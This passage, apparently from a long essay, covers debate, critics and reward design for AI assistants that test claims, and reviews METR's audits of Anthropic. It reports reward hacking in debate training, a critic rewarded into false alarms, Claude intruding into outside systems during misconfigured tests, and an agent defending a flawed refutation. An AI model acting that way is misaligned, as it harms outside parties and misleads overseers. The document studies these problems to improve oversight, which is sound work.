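When the consultant was wrong, judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it half the time. Judges' confidence also matched the results less well after consultancies than after debates, as measured by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and result. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies and 0.231 after debates, where lower is better. Giving a confidence of 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

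These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen with an assistant that only refutes. Combining the two columns, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. An assistant that always attacks the claim is right whenever the claim is false. If a share $f$ of the claims is false, reviewers who responded like these judges would be right in

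$$0.84f + 0.37(1-f)$$

of the cases. This passes the 70% that judges reached with debate only if more than about 70% of the claims are false. With 30% false claims, reviewers would be right 51% of the time, which is worse than the judges did before getting any help. With 85% false claims, as in the earlier example of patent applications, they would be right 77% of the time and a debate might only get in the way.

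The estimate assumes that debate works equally well on true and false claims, and that reviewers would trust the assistant as much as these judges trusted the consultant. Professionals who know that the assistant argues against every claim would presumably discount what it says. They can also usually open the sources, which the judges could not. Both differences should reduce the harm, but neither study measured by how much.

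Rahman and colleagues found that debate also beat consultancy with AI judges. GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of debates when it judged without a persona, about as often as the human judges. It reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and also told the debaters about them. These results are more encouraging than Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges. The benefit of debate seems to vary with the model and the question, so a developer who plans to replace human judges with a model would have to test that model on the kind of claim it will judge.

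### A critic that is free to agree

A full debate doubles the reading, so a shorter form would be useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested one in which a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Unlike a debater, the critic had no assigned side. As with CriticGPT, the judge could see everything the critic commented on.

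In the version used for comparison, the first model defended its own solution and nobody criticized it. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference. Those critics were hardly better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarize the criticism without checking it.

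With only five pairings, this explanation is a plausible hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers, adds competition mathematics and reports accuracy gains of 2.5 to 10.9 points in five of eight pairings. In one of those five, the critic only offset the harm done by one-sided advocacy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model scored 0.75 at judging mathematics solutions when it read only the solution. Its score fell to 0.68 after the larger model defended the solution, and returned to 0.75 when a critic was added.

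In the pairings where the critic helped, nearly all the benefit came from its first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This would make sense if a judge mostly needs a second, independent opinion. A tool for reviewers could therefore start with one assistant that makes the case and another that checks it, without rebuttals.

A commenter on the update objected that this is not really debate, because a critic that may agree is just part of a more elaborate grading system. That matters to anyone who wants to know whether debate can control a model that is trying to deceive. For a reviewer, letting the critic agree is useful because it makes the critic's verdict informative. If a critic objects to 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones, its objection has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the claim being false, even before the reviewer reads its reasons.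 An assistant told to object would object to every claim, so the fact that it objects has a ratio of 1, and the reviewer can only go by whether its evidence is sound.

The judge still has to check the critic's argument, because even judges that benefited from critics overall did much worse when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges were mostly rubber-stamping the opinion of a critic that was usually right.

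### Rewarding a model for persuading the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate as a training method in which models learn from winning and losing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model this way on mathematics problems. One copy of the model writes a solution, and another copy criticizes it. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress, not to set these rewards.

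For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic, so that the solver's reward came from the judge's unaided verdict. The solver's reward kept rising, but after a while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to satisfy the judge without being right. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher and then held steady:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
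| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The stability matters more than the two extra points because, in fields where nobody has the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic's role in the experiment is closer to that of a reviewer's assistant, and its results are less encouraging. In most runs, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws. It often confirmed correct solutions early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward favored criticism. If a solution is right and the judge would accept it in all eight votes, a critic that confirms it receives no reward, while one whose quibble turns a single vote against the solution receives 0.125. An assistant rewarded only when the reviewer rejects a claim would have the same incentive to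 raise false alarms.

The obvious fix is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict, whichever that is. Kenton and colleagues tried this in a separate experiment, using the known answers. The critic improved only slowly, although another version of the training showed that it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They suggest that the judge responded too little or too inconsistently to the critic's arguments for the critic to learn from it. This reward therefore requires a set of known correct verdicts, and its effectiveness depends on how well the judge responds to good arguments.

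Trained debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors. In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic won almost every time, so the researchers restricted it to between 50 and 150 words. The limit kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Human judges also respond to things other than evidence. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments in a more persuasive style without changing the story's facts. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Rewarding a search assistant for changing a reviewer's mind would therefore partly reward its style.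 Style may have a smaller effect in ordinary arguments, because Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges.

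## What to reward: the cases compared

People want different things from a search tool in the eight cases, and developers can measure different things in each.

| Case | What counts as a find | Source of the gold set | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Who runs the search | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic discovery | Any document relevant to a request | Lawyers' labels on samples | The opponent may lose a good case | Reading time | The side whose claim is under test | No formal reward; courts look at estimated recall |
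| Systematic reviews | Every eligible study, whatever its result | Studies that past reviews cited | A skewed average | Reading time | The review team | Recall, then precision |
| Patent examination | A document, or a pair, that defeats the claim | Citations by examiners and hired searchers | An invalid patent | A dispute with the applicant | The examiner | Cited documents in small result sets |
| Agents given a wrong hypothesis | A document that names the right answer | Fictional documents that the researchers wrote | The user keeps a false belief | The user gives up a true one | The agent | Nothing, because these were tests and not training |
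| Contradiction retrieval | A passage that conflicts with the claim | Passages that a model or a Wikipedia editor changed | The reader sees only restatements | A passage to read and discard | The retriever | Ranking contradictions above paraphrases |
| Training search agents | The passage that settles the question | Wikipedia passages behind each question | A repeated error passes as fact | The agent rejects a true answer | The agent | Usually the right answer alone |
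| AI critics | A real flaw in the text | Planted errors and expert judgements | The flaw stays in | Checking time, or a spoiled right answer | The critic, mostly within one text | Human preferences, correct grades or better revisions |
| AI debate | An argument that leads the judge to the right answer | Questions with known answers | The judge believes a false claim | The judge rejects a true one | A model on each side | Winning the judge's vote |

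The goal of legal discovery and systematic reviews is to find everything relevant. In discovery nobody knows in advance which email will matter, and in a systematic review every trial can shift the average, so each additional find has some value. A patent examiner needs only one document, or a pair, that defeats the claim, and gains little from finding more. Critics and debaters mostly have the text or the facts already and must argue from them, so their success also depends on whether a person follows and believes the argument.

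A recall of 50% therefore means finding half of the evidence in a systematic review, but only an even chance of success in a patent search with a single decisive document. The kind of search a reviewer needs depends more on the claim than on the profession. In the same lawsuit, a lawyer may need the whole record to test "5% of these gearboxes fail" and a single email to test "we knew nothing about the defect", so one fixed reward for "legal search" would suit only one of these claims.

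### Five rewards

A developer can reward right verdicts with only a true-or-false label for each claim, but this reward doesn't depend on the evidence the assistant finds. In the patent tests, Qwen3.6-27B used fewer than a fifth of the examiners' documents and decided as well as Claude Opus 5, which used almost a third. A verdict also leaves out much of what reviewers produce. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. A reward based only on the verdict would give METR no credit for finding the evidence inadequate.

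Rewarding recall alone does not limit how much someone has to read. Kawano and colleagues trained their patent model on one batch of searches with several different rewards. One round of preference training on recall alone raised recall from 80% to 93%, but the median size of the smallest set containing a cited document grew from 768 to 823. Narrowing credit produced a recall of 92% and a median of 393. Different training procedures explain part of the gap, since rewarding recall by weighting whole searches produced a recall of 89% and a median of 635.

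Rewarding the assistant for evidence found in small sets of documents fixes this, but doesn't count how many sets the reviewer has to open. It also gives every cited document the same weight, whether or not that document would defeat the claim. Like recall, it is undefined for a claim that no document refutes.

Rewarding an assistant for persuading the reviewer requires no gold set, so it is attractive in fields where nobody knows the answers. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the reviewer was right to be persuaded. Kenton and colleagues' critic largely stopped confirming correct solutions under such a reward, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment a more persuasive style moved verdicts by almost nine percentage points. Using a group of reviewers may not correct this. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched to the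 majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct minority was more confident. The pattern reversed when the panel was diverse.

The reviewer's own accuracy is the closest of the five to what a reviewer wants, but it takes the most work to measure. Suppose reviewers are right 60% of the time without an assistant, and a developer hopes to raise this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the developer needs about 360 judgements with the assistant and 360 without it. At an hour each, that is 720 hours for one comparison, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of scored attempts. A model could stand in for the reviewer during training, but Kenton and colleagues' critic improved only slowly when they rewarded it for a model judge's accuracy. Accuracy also gives misses and false alarms equal weight and doesn't reflect how long the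 reviewer spent.

### A hundred invented claims

Suppose a developer tests three search assistants on 100 claims. Forty are false, and the developer knows one document that refutes each. The other sixty are sound. Assistant A finds 38 of the refuting documents but wrongly attacks 30 sound claims. Assistant B is more cautious, finding 28 of the documents and wrongly attacking 2 sound claims. Assistant C correctly labels 36 false claims and 54 sound ones, but cites only 12 of the refuting documents. It may have learned which kinds of claim tend to be false.

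| Assistant | Refuting documents found | Sound claims attacked | Correct null results | Correct verdicts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 30 | 30 | 68 | 95% |
| B | 28 | 2 | 58 | 86 | 70% |
| C | 12 | 6 | 54 | 90 | 30% |

A verdict reward ranks C first, then B, then A, and rewarding recall reverses the order. Neither ranking helps a reviewer much. C has no refuting document for 30 of the 42 claims it calls false, so the reviewer would have to repeat those searches. Almost half of A's attacks are mistaken.

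A mixed reward could give 1 point for each find, take away 0.25 for each false alarm and add 0.25 for each correct null result. The last column shows what happens when a find earns 2 points.

| Assistant | Score at 1 point per find | Score at 2 points per find |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 − 7.5 + 7.5 = 38 | 76 − 7.5 + 7.5 = 76 |
| B | 28 − 0.5 + 14.5 = 42 | 56 − 0.5 + 14.5 = 70 |
| C | 12 − 1.5 + 13.5 = 24 | 24 − 1.5 + 13.5 = 36 |

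B scores higher when a find earns 1 point, A scores higher when it earns 2, and they tie at 1.4. A has 10 more finds than B and 28 more false alarms, or 2.8 false alarms for each extra find. Each false alarm lowers the score by half a point, because the assistant loses 0.25 and also misses the 0.25 it would have earned for a correct null result. A reviewer willing to check three bad objections to get one more good one should therefore choose A. A patent examiner with a day for each application might accept that trade, but one with two hours probably would not.

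The right weights also depend on how many claims are false. If only 10 of the 100 were false and the assistants kept the same rates, A would average 9.5 finds and 45 false alarms, and B 7 finds and 3 false alarms. A find would then have to be worth more than 8.4 points for A to outscore B. If a developer trains an assistant on a balanced set of claims but sells it to people who mostly review sound ones, it will attack claims too often.

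An assistant that never searches and always reports "nothing found" would earn 15 points on the original hundred claims, and 22.5 if only ten were false. But dropping the reward for null results changes the ranking, since A would then lead B by 30.5 to 27.5 even at 1 point per find. A better solution is to reward a null result only when the log records a real search, and to plant documents and test whether such searches find them.

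Which assistant makes a reviewer most accurate depends on how carefully the reviewer checks the documents. A careful reviewer, who rejects a claim only when a document really refutes it, would judge 98 claims correctly with A, 88 with B and 72 with C, which is the ranking by recall. A credulous reviewer, who repeats each assistant's verdict, would judge 68, 86 and 90 correctly, which is the ranking by verdicts. A reviewer who checks the documents but is fooled by some of the false alarms would still do better with A than with B, as long as that share is below about 36%. A developer who tests the assistants with patient volunteers may therefore pick the wrong one for people in a hurry.

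### What a null result should report

"No refuting document found" is a finding only if somebody can tell how hard the assistant looked. For the umbrella with the lamp and the moisture sensor, a useful report might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | Why the examiner needs it |
|---|---|---|
| What would count | "Frame, lamp and sensor in one document published before 3 May 2024" | It fixes the target of the search |
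| Where it looked | "Patents in English, Japanese and Korean; no shop catalogues" | The decisive document may be somewhere else |
| How it looked | Every query, prompt and filter, with the model's version | Somebody else can repeat or challenge the search |
| What it read | "2,140 documents returned, 160 opened" | Agents often leave good results unopened |
| Why it stopped | "Used all 50 searches" | Running out of searches says nothing about the prior art |
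| How well it finds such documents | "Found 41 of 50 planted documents" | It gives the null result its weight |
| Nearest miss | "A folding umbrella with a lamp and a hand switch" | It may be half of a pair that defeats the claim |

The planted documents matter most for interpreting the null result. Finding 41 of 50 suggests a detection rate of 82%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 90%. If the examiner put the chance that a refuting document exists at 30% before the search, finding none lowers it to between about 4% and 12%. Planted documents may be easier to find than real ones, so the remaining chance could be higher.

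The report should also distinguish between contradiction, lack of support and a crashed search. People confuse such things too. For example, METR's review of the argument about Opus 4.6 found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much these details can matter. In some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet, and Claude broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic used an agentic search to pick out test transcripts with possible internet access, scanned about 141,000 of them, and reported three incidents in July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident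 in them.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. This null result is much better than the one in July because Anthropic reported the scope, the method, the count at each stage and a test on known cases.

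The test on known cases is still weak. The scan found all four, which shows with 95% confidence only that it detects more than about 47% of such incidents. Even that assumes the four are typical, and they all came from tests by one outside partner. An elusion test on the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside would hardly help, because if reviewers read 3,000 of them and found nothing, up to about 470,000 bad ones could remain. Planting about sixty altered transcripts of different kinds would take much less work and be more informative.

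### An assistant that always attacks

A sceptic might call an assistant built to refute claims dishonest by design, because it leaves out any evidence that supports them. The consultancy experiments lend this objection some support. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it half the time when a consultant argued against it.

Assistants can also mislead by defending a refutation they have already announced. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an AI research agent that declared a hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated itself. In its notes, the agent raised the possibility that the artificial data were harder than real data, then dismissed it with irrelevant arguments. But accuracy had reached 100% in an earlier version of the same test, which had stronger signals in the data. A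 reviewer who read only the headline would have been badly misled, though this single case doesn't show how often this happens.

One reply is to show the reviewer the evidence on both sides. The debate experiments support this, because an opposing debater mainly stopped people from abandoning right answers. But the order of the two sides needs care. Earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and ran every debate in both orders. AI readers have a similar weakness. In Xiao and Yu's experiment with only three tool calls, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the wrong answer in 69% of the trials where the document for that answer came first and the model also opened the document for the right one.

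A two-sided display can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the inspector puts the used car's bill for a new bumper, with its likelihood ratio of 20, beside ten clean safety inspections. If each inspection passes 95% of undamaged cars and 90% of repaired ones, the ten passes together have a ratio of only 0.58, even if they are independent. They lower the probability of an accident from 69% to 56%, still far above the original 10%, even though a count of ten documents to one seems to favor the seller. The display should therefore show how much each document counts, or at least why, instead of a tally.

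The other reply is to separate the search from the argument. One component collects documents under a rule that ignores which side they favour, as a systematic review's protocol does, and is rewarded for recall. Another component then writes the case against the claim from those documents, and the reviewer can see the full list. This separation also makes it easier to tell whether a mistake came from the search or the reasoning. GLM-5, for example, usually opened the contrary evidence but sometimes still gave the wrong answer.

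Separation seems the better default for statistical claims. It matters less for a claim of absence, which one genuine document can refute. The reviewer knows that the assistant was looking for faults, but people who read the objections later, such as an editor or a jury, may not. Those who don't know are the most likely to be misled, so the assistant's instructions should stay attached to its output.

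### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

Outside evaluation of AI developers has the same difficulty as discovery, because the developer under review holds much of the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, widespread misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Both are claims that something is probably absent, so a single document would seldom refute either outright, but it could change the odds a great deal.

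In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A null result needs a statement about whether the methods could have found a problem, and they gave one, saying they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

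METR's reviewers based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. After Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a point of method, but did not change its conclusions.

The reviewers therefore had no company archive to search. An AI search tool could have compared parts of the report with each other or with public sources, but it could not have found an internal message that contradicted the report. The internal version was still useful, because examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

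A rough calculation shows how much access to Anthropic's records matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the records contain evidence that would change METR's conclusion. If that evidence had a 20% chance of appearing in the report, and METR had a 90% chance of noticing it there, finding nothing would lower the 30% only to 26%. If METR could search the records itself and had a 70% chance of finding the evidence, finding nothing would lower the figure to 11%.

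METR has had more access on other occasions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts from Anthropic with and without redactions, along with other material. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) combined unpublished evidence from the company with its own measurements of the model. An evaluator that can run tests doesn't depend entirely on what the developer has written down.

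The clearest contrast is with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed on 5 November. METR had the private report and extensive other data for this review. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that, in the public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The October and November reviews tested different claims, so they are not a clean comparison of high and low access, but METR could not have found this difference between the two versions by reading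 the public report more closely.

Even then, Anthropic chose what to share. Brinsa writes that METR saw internal training figures and benchmark scores for unreleased models and spoke to researchers, but that the company could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and a null report could include a similar table.

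Future reviewers should be able to look for themselves. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The October review had started earlier, and its reviewers did not have this access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require some redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto publication. If the METR team searches with a tool that Anthropic built, the team should first plant some documents to see what the tool misses.

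In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, thinks AI companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, a problem that access won't solve. An assistant can't do much with "the risk is low", but it could begin by proposing narrower rival claims, such as "the monitoring misses most sabotage that is spread over several sessions", and listing the records that each would leave if it were true. Cotra also wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. METR has not fully done this either. When it investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, it described its methods but did not publish its prompts, the kind of material that the court ordered Oreskes's team to disclose.

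A verdict reward would be nearly useless for training such an assistant. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in May, October and November 2026, so an assistant that always answered "agree" would have matched METR every time without producing any of its objections. Past incidents could supply a small gold set instead. A developer could give the assistant the records as they stood before an incident came to light, ask it to test the claim that nothing had gone wrong, and reward it for finding the transcripts that people found later. Anthropic's fourth incident would make a good test case because the company missed it in its own search.
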